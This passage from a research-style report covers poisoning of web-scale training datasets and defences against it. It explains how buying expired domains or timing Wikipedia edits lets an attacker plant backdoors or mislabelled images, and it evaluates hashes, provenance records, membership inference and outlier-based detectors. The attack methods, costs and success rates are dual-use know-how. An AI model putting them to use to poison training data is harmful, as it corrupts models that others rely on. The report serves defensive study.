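| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| LAION-5B, English part | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
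| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |

For LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought control of about 200,000 images, but many attacks need a much smaller budget. At domain registration prices from July 2023, controlling 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor worked about half the time at that share, though they could also write the captions.

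Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but even a dataset downloaded on the day of its release can contain them. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000, were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse before the release.

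### Counting the downloads

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can pass altered images only to people who download them after the purchase, not to those using old copies. To measure how often people still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 their server logged every request, about 15 million a month.

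Search engines and other crawlers visit such domains too, so the researchers counted a dataset download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of the address's requests to their domains also had to be for images in that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, this cut the number of image requests per month from 51,000 to 28,000. The order of the requests supports the count, because most visitors went through the images in the same arbitrary order as the published table, which is hard to explain unless they were working from it.

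Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because their method misses anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses. The largest lists had fewer full downloads than some smaller ones, but people often make subsets of them, such as LAION-Aesthetics. A swapped image reaches every later download of a subset that includes its link.

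Carlini and colleagues did not poison any of these downloads. Their server returned a "not found" error for each image request, so users were no worse off than if the domain had stayed unregistered. The front page of each site explained the study and offered the domain back to its former owner.

### Training on swapped images

An attacker who controls only images has to find existing captions that suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model classify one photo as an apple, they found 1,000 rows with "apple" in the caption and an image on a domain that was for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with that photo. The model then trained on the photo with many different captions about apples, much as in Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single photo, except that the attacker had not written the captions.

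They did this for ten photos, each with a different wrong label. For ten other photos, all harmless, they used rows that LAION had marked as unsafe, to make a content filter block those photos. They used 1,000 rows per photo, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each of the two goals would have cost at most $1,000. Because training is expensive, they tested all twenty attacks in one run, which poisoned about 0.005% of the dataset. They trained a ViT-B/32 model for 32 epochs with a batch size of 3,072.

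The misclassification worked for six of the ten photos (60%). The success rate for the false unsafe label is above 90% in the main text but 90%, or nine out of ten, in the appendix. Both results come from one trained model, and another training run might shift all the results together. Even if the ten photos were independent trials, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. As in the earlier work, the test used the exact photo that was in the training data.

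The experiment shows that the attack can work in a dataset of 400 million pairs without control of the captions. It also gives some evidence on whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis got a 40% success rate on a single photo with 3 pairs in 3 million. This experiment used 1,000 pairs per photo, which was over 300 times as many and 2.5 times the share, but the success rate was only moderately higher. If the number alone mattered, 1,000 pairs should have worked almost every time. However, the captions, architecture and batch size also differed, and nobody tried fewer than 1,000 pairs per photo, so a smaller number might have worked just as well.

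The unsafe-content test targeted Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Swapping the images behind LAION's links now can't change the released filter, because it uses an encoder that OpenAI finished training in 2021. The attack would affect a filter of the same design whose encoder was trained on the swapped images.

### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already altered a dataset this way, by looking for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions, and among its domains with more than ten images, one met both conditions. A reseller had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison of the files found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had briefly let the registration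 lapse and re-encoded their images.

Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M files, so researchers compared the CLIP embeddings released with the dataset in November 2021 with embeddings of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. Of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million served at least one changed image by August. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

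This is reassuring about two datasets up to 2022, but it doesn't prove that nobody poisoned them. Most of the changed domains in LAION-400M went unexamined, and an attacker could serve poisoned images for a few weeks and then restore the old ones. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, slides on the same work, Carlini (2023) remarks that thousands of papers on attacking machine learning have led to almost no real attacks. *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, an entry in the AI attack catalogue PromptRiskDB, classifies the split-view attack as an exercise by researchers.

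### Hashes and what they cost

Standard computer security has a remedy for swapped files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The curators compute the code $h_i=H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ when they collect it, and publish it in the table. The download program computes the code of the file $x'_i$ it receives and keeps the file only if

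$$
H(x'_i)=h_i
$$

This stops split-view poisoning completely if the curators' own copy was clean, the table is genuine and the program runs the check. FaceScrub and PubFig, another collection of celebrity photos, had published hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes.

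Strict checks also reject images that websites have resized, cropped or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who required a match would lose 1.8 million pairs, nearly all presumably harmless. Jia and colleagues' experiment with small samples of web data showed that losing that much data can noticeably weaken a model.

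For LAION-400M, comparing embeddings gives a rough estimate of how many images a hash check would reject. By August 2022, about 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, had a cosine similarity below 0.99 with the original. A hash check would reject all of these, along with any files that had changed without moving the embedding that far. But the count was already 175 million in April, and because it rose so little in four months, part of it may come from differences in how the downloads processed the images, not from changes on websites. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half of the images no longer match after a year.

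Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that many familiar attacks on websites also depend on missing protections, and still succeed because people don't always use the known defences. The reviewers are right that the remedy isn't new, but using it may force dataset users to throw away half of their files, which software distributors rarely have to do.

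A perceptual hash is a code designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so checking it discards fewer images than requiring an exact match. COYO-700M includes one for each image. Because the check tolerates small differences, attackers can adjust a different picture until its code matches. Carlini and colleagues conclude from earlier work against such hashes that they would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They did not try to get their own poisoned images past one, so how much the check would hinder an attacker remains unmeasured.

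### Central copies and timed edits

Curators could instead store the images and give everyone the same files, as the makers of YFCC100M did. Expired domains then no longer matter, and harmless changes to the images don't accumulate. But the curators have to pay for storage and take on the privacy and copyright problems that led LAION to publish links. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes a different attack on training data, recommends keeping such a copy, known to be clean, and using strong hashes to check other copies against it. Checking is easy when a platform hosts the files. Hugging Face, for example, names each large file in its storage after its SHA-256 hash, as an employee pointed out in *File checksums*. For a dataset of links, that hash covers only the table of links and not the images.

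A central copy also preserves any tampering present when the curators made it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within half an hour when the process would reach a given article. A false edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. They made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. That estimate ignores bans and rate limits, which would stop most attempts on that scale. This mainly threatens language models, which train on the text. Wikipedia could process articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

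### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B already had hashes, but only of the addresses and captions, so they couldn't reveal a changed image. The original LAION-400M files are gone, so its new hashes were probably computed from a later download. If so, any image swapped before that download would match its hash.

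Among newer datasets, *DataComp* (2023) includes a SHA-256 hash for every image in its pool and describes the hashes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC were released without hashes the same year, after the first version of the study. A smaller share of their data was on expired domains than in older datasets, between 0.09% and 0.24%, but for each one $1,000 would still have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images.

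The download program matters at least as much as the dataset. About three-quarters of the requests to the purchased domains came from img2dataset, so Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to the program. In October 2026 that option was still off by default. The program's PyPI page recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and notes that some of the rejected images are still good. LAION also made the hashes for LAION-400M optional. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

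The page's example uses MD5, an older hash function. The known practical attacks on MD5 produce two files with the same hash only when the attacker creates both. A website owner who planned the attack before the dataset was collected could therefore prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same hash, and swap them later. Someone who buys a lapsed domain has to match a picture that someone else made, so *Trainwreck* overstates the danger in that case when it warns that attackers may easily alter a poisoned file to match an MD5 hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness that would let an attacker create two matching files.

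NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to verify datasets before using them and to sign them digitally on arrival. CADE Project's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* notes that the guidance covers both expired domains and edits timed to snapshots. A signature made on arrival can reveal later changes to the data, but not images that were swapped before the download. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that computes a compact fingerprint of a whole dataset, so that two teams can compare their copies without exchanging the data. The comparison could reveal differences between two downloads of the same list of links, though some of those differences may be harmless.

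People are still downloading the old lists. In August 2024, LAION replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, which is also a table of links (LAION, 2024). The Decoder reports that it has 5.5 billion pairs and that LAION removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. LAION used hashes to find known illegal images, which doesn't protect the remaining links against later swaps. Hugging Face showed 4,269 downloads of one English part of the new list in the month to 24 June 2026. Not everyone who downloads the table fetches the images, but those who do depend on whoever owns the domains now. The figures for the share of expired domains in LAION's lists date from 2022. The shares have probably grown since then, because they were larger in older datasets, although resellers may have bought some of the names.

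## Tracing where training data and weights came from

A developer can use a matching hash to confirm that a downloaded image is the file the curators had, but not to find out who took the photo, who wrote the caption or whether anyone may train on the pair. Integrity means a file is unchanged since some earlier moment. Provenance is a record of where data or weights came from and what people did to them. Rights to use them depend on the law and the owner's terms. An exact copy of a stolen photograph has integrity, and a checkpoint with a full training history may still come with a licence that forbids commercial use.

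### What a LAION entry records

One LAION-5B entry that Schuhmann and colleagues print is a picture of a chair captioned "Green Apple Chair". For this pair and every other, LAION published an ID number, the image's web address and dimensions, the caption, the CLIP similarity score, and the output of two detectors, one for unsafe content and one for watermarks.

| Question | What LAION published | What a user would still need |
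|---|---|---|
| Is it the same image? | Address, width and height | A hash of the file, which LAION computed only in 2023 |
| Who made the pair, and how? | Address, caption, similarity score | The page it came from, the date of the crawl, the photographer, the caption's author |
| May I use it? | Watermark score | The owner, the licence, the website's terms |

The watermark score is the nearest substitute for rights information, because picture agencies watermark their previews. But the score is an estimate from a classifier, and photos without a watermark have owners too. The image address often doesn't identify the page where the image appeared, since many websites keep their pictures on a separate host.

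Outsiders can reproduce only one part of the pair's history, the similarity score, by running the same public ViT-B/32 on the same image and caption. However, they can't check the history of that model.

### From OpenAI's data to OpenCLIP and beyond

OpenAI trained CLIP on image-text pairs that it did not disclose. LAION used CLIP to filter its own data, then trained new models on the filtered data with OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training CLIP-style models. Stability AI used the text encoder from one of these models in Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022. In 2023, it combined the text encoder from another with the one from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion XL therefore depends on OpenAI's undisclosed pairs both because it includes weights trained on them and because LAION selected data using a model trained on them.

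LAION used CLIP for more than its cut-off. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the detectors for pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images work on CLIP embeddings. So does the estimator used to pick 120 million "aesthetic" images, one of the subsets used to train Stable Diffusion. A developer tracing an OpenCLIP model might reasonably stop at LAION's public list and miss that LAION used an undocumented model to choose what went on it.

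An error in CLIP can reach OpenCLIP only through this selection, because the two share no weights. If CLIP scores one kind of image-text pair too high, OpenCLIP trains on too many pairs of that kind. If CLIP fails to recognise something, it gives low scores to correct captions for it, so those pairs are filtered out and OpenCLIP has less chance to learn it. A backdoor in CLIP wouldn't transfer directly to OpenCLIP, but it could cause high scores for images that contain the trigger and are paired with the attacker's caption. The filter could then accept poisoned pairs that a clean filter would reject, though someone would still have to publish those pairs.

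CLIP's bias toward images that contain words from their own captions is the best-measured candidate for an inherited preference. Lin and colleagues drew common words on blank backgrounds and measured each model's similarity score between the picture of a word and the word itself.

| Model | Training pairs | Selected with CLIP scores? | Mean similarity | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | Not known | 0.317 | 63.3% |
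| OpenCLIP | 2 billion from LAION | Yes | 0.368 | 66.6% |
| DataComp, large pool | 1.28 billion | No | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| DataComp, medium pool | 128 million | No | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 100 million from LAION, images with detected text removed | Yes | 0.163 | 52.6% |

OpenCLIP shows the preference more strongly than CLIP, as one would expect if the filter passed it on. But the model trained on DataComp's large pool, which nobody filtered by similarity, also scores higher than CLIP. Web captions often repeat the words in a picture even without such a filter. Raw similarities from separately trained models also aren't strictly comparable, so the table can't show how much the filter contributed.

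A comparison of datasets supports the same conclusion, with similar uncertainty. In Conceptual 12M, which was filtered with rules rather than CLIP scores, 37% of images contain text and 6% of caption words appear in the image. In LAION's English pairs, which were filtered by CLIP score, the figures are 55% and 15%. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the filtering may not explain the gap.

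Lin and colleagues sorted LAION pairs by how much the CLIP score changed when the text printed in the image was removed, then trained ResNet-50 models on 3 million pairs from each group. Pairs whose score rose without the text had an average original score of 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a higher average original score, 0.376, but were nearly useless for learning to recognise objects, producing a model with 0.9% accuracy. These are extreme subsets, and a real filter keeps a mixture. Images containing text can also help with tasks that involve reading. BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, scored 19.1% on questions that require reading text in a photo when all its pre-training images contained text, compared with 15.4% when the images were chosen at random. It did two points worse on ordinary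 questions.

To isolate what a model inherits from the CLIP that selected its training data, someone would have to select from the same pool twice, once with a normal CLIP and once with a deliberately altered one, and look for the alteration in the models trained on each selection. Wang and colleagues came close to this for an accidental preference when they compared CLIP selection with random selection and found that CLIP selection lowered scores on cultural diversity. The risk from a planted preference is still inferred from how filters work.

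### Illegal images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, compared exact and perceptual (PhotoDNA) hashes of the images with lists of known illegal files. He then used classifiers and searched for images with similar embeddings to find further candidates. The researchers did not view the material, but passed matches to child-protection organisations, which confirmed them where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

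404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside parties validated. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) says the study covered more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and that the researchers called their count "a significant undercount".

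LAION withdrew the dataset and spent eight months on a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with image hashes it had computed in March 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' work on swapped images, so nobody had to open a suspect link. The overlapping lists matched 2,236 links in total, including Thiel's 1,008.

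LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes larger estimates, but the bound applies only to material that the partner organisations knew of by July 2024. The number of reachable images is probably smaller, because many of the matched links were likely dead. But LAION's exact hashes would miss a known picture that someone had resized, and matching against a list of known images cannot find new ones. The Stanford warning of an undercount and LAION's upper bound can therefore both be right.

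When LAION removed 2,236 links to illegal images, it also removed many other entries so that nobody could identify the illegal links by comparing the old and new lists. The standard version leaves out 65 million entries that had both a high unsafe-content score and suspicious keywords, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. People who hold an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new list without learning which few were illegal. The dataset shrank from 5.85 to 5.53 billion entries, and 176 million is only about half of that drop. LAION gives no reason for the rest in its announcement.

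### Personal data in CommonPool

There are lists of known illegal images but no such lists of private documents, so an audit for personal data has to combine software with human checking. In 2025, Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, DataComp's pool of image-text pairs from the web, in this way. They took a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million pairs, used software to read text in the images and flag possible names and numbers, and then inspected the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

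The researchers used a keyword search to estimate how many job applications the pool contained. It turned up 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and the researchers could match 168 to a real person's online presence. Scaling up gave an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such images in the whole pool. The true number is probably higher, because the search was mainly in English and missed people without a public profile. Some of the documents included the applicant's disability, criminal record or religion, or their children's birth dates.

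DataComp's curators expected personal content, and their download program blurs faces by default. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and manually checked those where only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 contained a real human face that the curators' detector had missed, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the pool. Most of these faces are tiny. Users can also turn off the blurring, and the published coordinates of each detected face would help anyone collecting faces.

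An audit of this kind measures what is in the data, not what can be recovered from a model trained on it. Image generators have reproduced some training pictures almost exactly. A CLIP encoder outputs only embeddings, so it would leak information differently, such as by letting someone match a stranger's face to a name.

### Why deletion doesn't reach copies and weights

No central host holds the pictures in LAION's dataset, so nobody can recall them. When LAION removes a row from its table, the change reaches only people who download the table afterwards. Everyone else has to find out about the change and clean their own copy. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

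Deleting images at the source has the same limit. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. The server refused access in about a fifth of those failures. The captions, addresses and face coordinates were still in the table, and earlier downloaders still had the pictures. Deleting one copy of an image also leaves any other copies online. The owner of one document with a social security number had apparently posted it, but CommonPool linked to a second copy on an image-hosting site, which deleting the post wouldn't remove. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

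Trained weights are harder to correct. Each training example changes the weights slightly, and later examples build on that change, so deleting the file afterwards does not undo its effect. To be certain of removing its influence, a developer has to train the model again without it. Some researchers try to edit the finished model instead. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, for example, fine-tunes the text encoder so that a person's name gets the same embedding as a neutral phrase. This hides the link between the name and the person's images from anyone who queries the model by that name.

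Besides a clean list, the Stanford researchers wanted owners of datasets derived from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion (Fortune, 2023). When Re-LAION-5B came out in August 2024, Thiel praised it but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed the old Stable Diffusion version from Hugging Face that week and described this as planned housekeeping. The removal stopped new downloads from the company's page, but people could still use existing copies. It is unclear how much the illegal images had influenced the model. The Stanford report considered some influence likely, but not necessarily drastic.

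Poisoned pairs raise the same problem. If LAION found some today, it could remove them from its list within days, but every OpenCLIP model from 2022 would keep whatever it had learned from them.

### Inferring training data from a finished model

Without a record of the training data, an outsider can only test the model. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, start from the fact that training raises the similarity of matching pairs. Their simplest test declares image $x$ and caption $y$ a member of the training set if

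$$
\cos\left(f(x),g(y)\right)>c
$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders and $c$ is a cut-off. A stronger test uses pairs that can't have been in the training set, such as those published after the model. It computes the average similarity of these non-members, takes unknown pairs with much higher similarity as probable members, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their embeddings.

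The table gives two measures of success. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of members that the test finds when its cut-off wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| Model and training data | Test | AUC | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | Similarity cut-off | 0.788 | 4.9% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | Trained classifier | 0.941 | 76.1% |
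| ResNet-50, Conceptual 12M | Similarity cut-off | 0.665 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, Conceptual 12M | Trained classifier | 0.795 | 37.2% |

Even the best of these results would be weak evidence about a single photograph. Suppose a picture agency checks 10,000 photos, of which 100 were in the training data. The trained classifier correctly flags 76 of the 100 but wrongly flags 99 others, so most of the photos it flags were not in the training data. The similarity cut-off correctly flags only five and wrongly flags 99.

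A more basic objection is that Ko and colleagues took members and non-members from different datasets. They did so because the LAION model had trained on all of LAION-400M, which left no non-members from that dataset. They argue that this resembles a real attack, in which the attacker collects non-members from elsewhere on the web. But LAION had kept only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, and the other datasets had no such filter. A similarity test would therefore separate LAION's pairs from the rest even with a model that had trained on neither. When Conceptual 12M supplied the members and LAION some of the non-members, the filter worked against the test and the AUC fell. The trained classifier has a further advantage because its known non-members come from the same datasets as the non-members in the test, so it can learn to recognise the style of a dataset.

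On several published test sets for membership inference, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated members from non-members better than the published attacks did, without using the attacked model. A sound test would instead hold back a random part of one dataset before training, then try to tell the held-back pairs from those used in training. Only OpenAI could run this test on CLIP, and it would need to have kept such a set.

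Identity inference tests whether a person, rather than a particular file, was in the training data. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* introduced it in 2022, and *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) describes the procedure. The tester gives the model photos of the person and a long list of names, then checks which name's embedding is closest to those of the photos. If the right name is consistently the closest, the model was probably trained on the person's face together with their name. A random guess among 1,000 names would be right 0.1% of the time, but the false-positive rate may be higher because a face gives clues to sex and origin. If those clues leave only 50 plausible names, a guess would be right 2% of the time.

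To run this test on a private person, the tester has to give the model's operator a photo of that person's face. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) avoids this by using only text that identifies the person. On CLIP models with ResNet encoders, it reports over 90% accuracy and finds 97–99% of the people who were in the data. In one comparison, the test finds 90% of members with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At those rates, if one in 100 people tested was in the data, about four out of five alarms would be false. As with images, the results also depend on how similar the members and non-members are. If the members are mostly celebrities and the non-members are mostly unknown, the test may only be measuring fame.

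None of these tests can replace a record of where the training data and weights came from. They can give a reason to ask the developer questions, but a negative result doesn't rule out a problem with the model.

### What guidance and law require

In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies published guidance that recommends tracking provenance with a signed, append-only log of every change to a dataset. NIST, the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025 that includes poisoning of both training data and models. It recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders check them, as a basic defence against hijacked domains. Both documents are voluntary, and following them can't recover the history of a dataset or model if nobody recorded it at the time.

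The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027. In the Commission's template, providers list the large public datasets they used and, for scraped data, the most-used 10% of domains, with a lower requirement for small companies. Such a summary could reveal that a model was trained on LAION-5B, but not whether the data included a particular photograph or whether someone had poisoned the data.

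CLIP-style encoders probably fall outside the rule. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, and an encoder generates none of these. The duty falls on the company that builds an assistant around the encoder, and that company may know nothing about how the encoder was trained.

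In the main European copyright case about an image-text dataset, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to compare it with its caption. The picture came from an agency's website whose terms forbade automated access. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under an exception for scientific research. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and also applied the general exception for text and data mining, because the agency's ban was in ordinary language and not in a form that software could read in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The rulings concern the copy LAION made while building its dataset and don't decide whether a company may train a commercial model on the listed images.

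Hong and colleagues point out that European data protection law covers personal data even when it is publicly accessible, while California law exempts much of the data that people have made public themselves. In their view, a company that trains on CommonPool can take on legal duties that the dataset's academic curators never had.

### Signing, file formats and names of weights

For weights, integrity is the easiest of the three questions to answer. OpenAI's CLIP software has compared each downloaded checkpoint with a known SHA-256 hash since 2021. Signing also identifies the publisher, who hashes all the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a standard tool for this, which can tie a signature to an ordinary company account and record it in a public log.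 A valid signature proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show whether the encoder was poisoned before it was signed.

File formats pose a separate danger. Developers long stored PyTorch models as "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Hugging Face's safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file can't run hidden code. This protects the user's computer but doesn't prevent backdoors in the model's behaviour, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights that either format can store.

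Model names are a less reliable way to trace weights. A model's name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a title, and many programs fetch whatever is currently under that name. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 reported that after some accounts were deleted, other people could register the same account names and upload models under the old titles. Unit 42 also showed that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered models under such abandoned names. Lapsed domains create the same weakness in image datasets, but here the new owner controls a whole encoder instead of a few pictures. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a local copy or by requesting an exact version by its hash. If the original is gone, a request by hash fails, which alerts the developer.

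## Filtering data and training to resist poison

Hashes and signatures can show that a dataset hasn't changed since its release, but not that it was clean when released. A developer with millions of pairs of unknown origin can also try to find and remove the poisoned ones, or train in a way that reduces their influence. Researchers have tested both approaches, but on datasets far smaller than LAION's.

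### What ordinary cleaning catches

Dataset builders commonly remove repeated images and drop pairs whose image and caption don't match. Removing repeats stops the simplest targeted poisoning, in which one file appears hundreds of times with different captions. But *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) notes that adding faint random noise makes each copy a different file without weakening the attack. Comparing embeddings could still reveal these copies, though it would also flag the many near-identical pictures found on ordinary websites. A backdoor attack doesn't need repeated images, because the attacker can put the trigger on many different photos.

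A similarity filter like LAION's should reject a photo of a dog with a caption about a banana but keep a pair whose image and caption match, even if the pair is poisoned. In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker puts the trigger only on real pictures of bananas with truthful captions, and the model learns to connect the trigger with bananas. BadCLIP++ partly follows this approach by keeping each picture's own caption and adding a phrase about the target.

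Zhang and colleagues tested how well similarity separates poisoned examples from clean ones in FashionIQ, a fine-tuning set of 18,000 examples. They computed cosine distances with a public CLIP ViT-B/16, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off would have removed the poison without also removing much of the clean data. But this test paired the trigger word "tank" with a target picture that suited it, so it shows only that well-matched poison can pass a similarity filter. A filter might do better on the poison in their main experiments, which paired "red" and "flower" with Hello Kitty.

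### Looking for isolated images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ignore the match between image and caption and look at where each image lies among the other embeddings. Images with the same trigger share a strong feature, so training gathers them into a tight group far from everything else. The detector works as follows:

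1. Train a CLIP model in the normal way on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Compare each image's embedding with those of a random sample of 2,048 pairs.
3. Give the image a score for how isolated it is within that sample.
4. Remove the pairs with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The random sample matters because poisoned images are close to one another. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about one sample in five contains any poison. A poisoned image that does turn up is usually the only one, and its nearest neighbours are clean images a long way off. One of the scores is the simplified local outlier factor:

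$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here $q$ is the image under test, $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the sample, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16. If $d_k$ is 0.9 for the image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. An image in a region where all the embeddings are equally far apart scores 1, so an image doesn't get a high score just for being in a sparse region.

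The test used the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still available to download. The table gives the AUC, here the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. It also gives the share of clean pairs flagged when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUC | ResNet-50: clean pairs flagged | ViT-B/16: AUC | ViT-B/16: clean pairs flagged |
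|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.9986 | 0.25% | 0.9642 | 22.9% |
| Faint picture laid over the whole image | 0.9988 | 0.03% | 0.8843 | 62.7% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 0.9710 | 11.2% | 0.7148 | 79.1% |
| One targeted photo | 0.9996 | 0.06% | 0.9851 | 5.7% |

With the ResNet-50 and the patch, a detector that catches about 218 of the 230 poisoned pairs also flags about 5,750 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. A flag therefore doesn't prove that whoever published an image poisoned it, but a developer can easily discard 5,750 clean pairs out of 2.3 million. Detection was much worse with the Vision Transformer, the type of encoder that most developers now use. Huang and colleagues suggest running the detector with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

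The detector also worked with far more poison than an attacker is likely to supply. With a patch on 5% of the images, the AUC was still 0.9987. At 10% it fell to 0.63, but raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to 0.9999. Isolation within the sample can't fully explain these results, because detection was still perfect at a rate of 1%, when a sample holds about 20 poisoned images, enough to make up all 16 nearest neighbours.

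Scoring took 15 minutes on four A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two detectors designed for ordinary classifiers. The 15 minutes don't include training the first model, which took about 100 processor-hours, or retraining on the cleaned data. The whole process therefore takes roughly twice as much computation as training once.

Huang and colleagues tested the whole defence by removing the most isolated 10% of pairs and retraining the ResNet-50 model. Seven of the nine attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time. The exceptions were a colour filter used as a trigger (9.6%) and a combination of three triggers with different targets (15.0%). Accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than a point, probably because many of the removed pairs were useless, such as those with placeholders for images that were no longer available. But a genuine photo of a wormsnake may also have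 few close neighbours, and the study's seven standard test sets don't show whether the filter removes the rare concepts that make web data valuable.

### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

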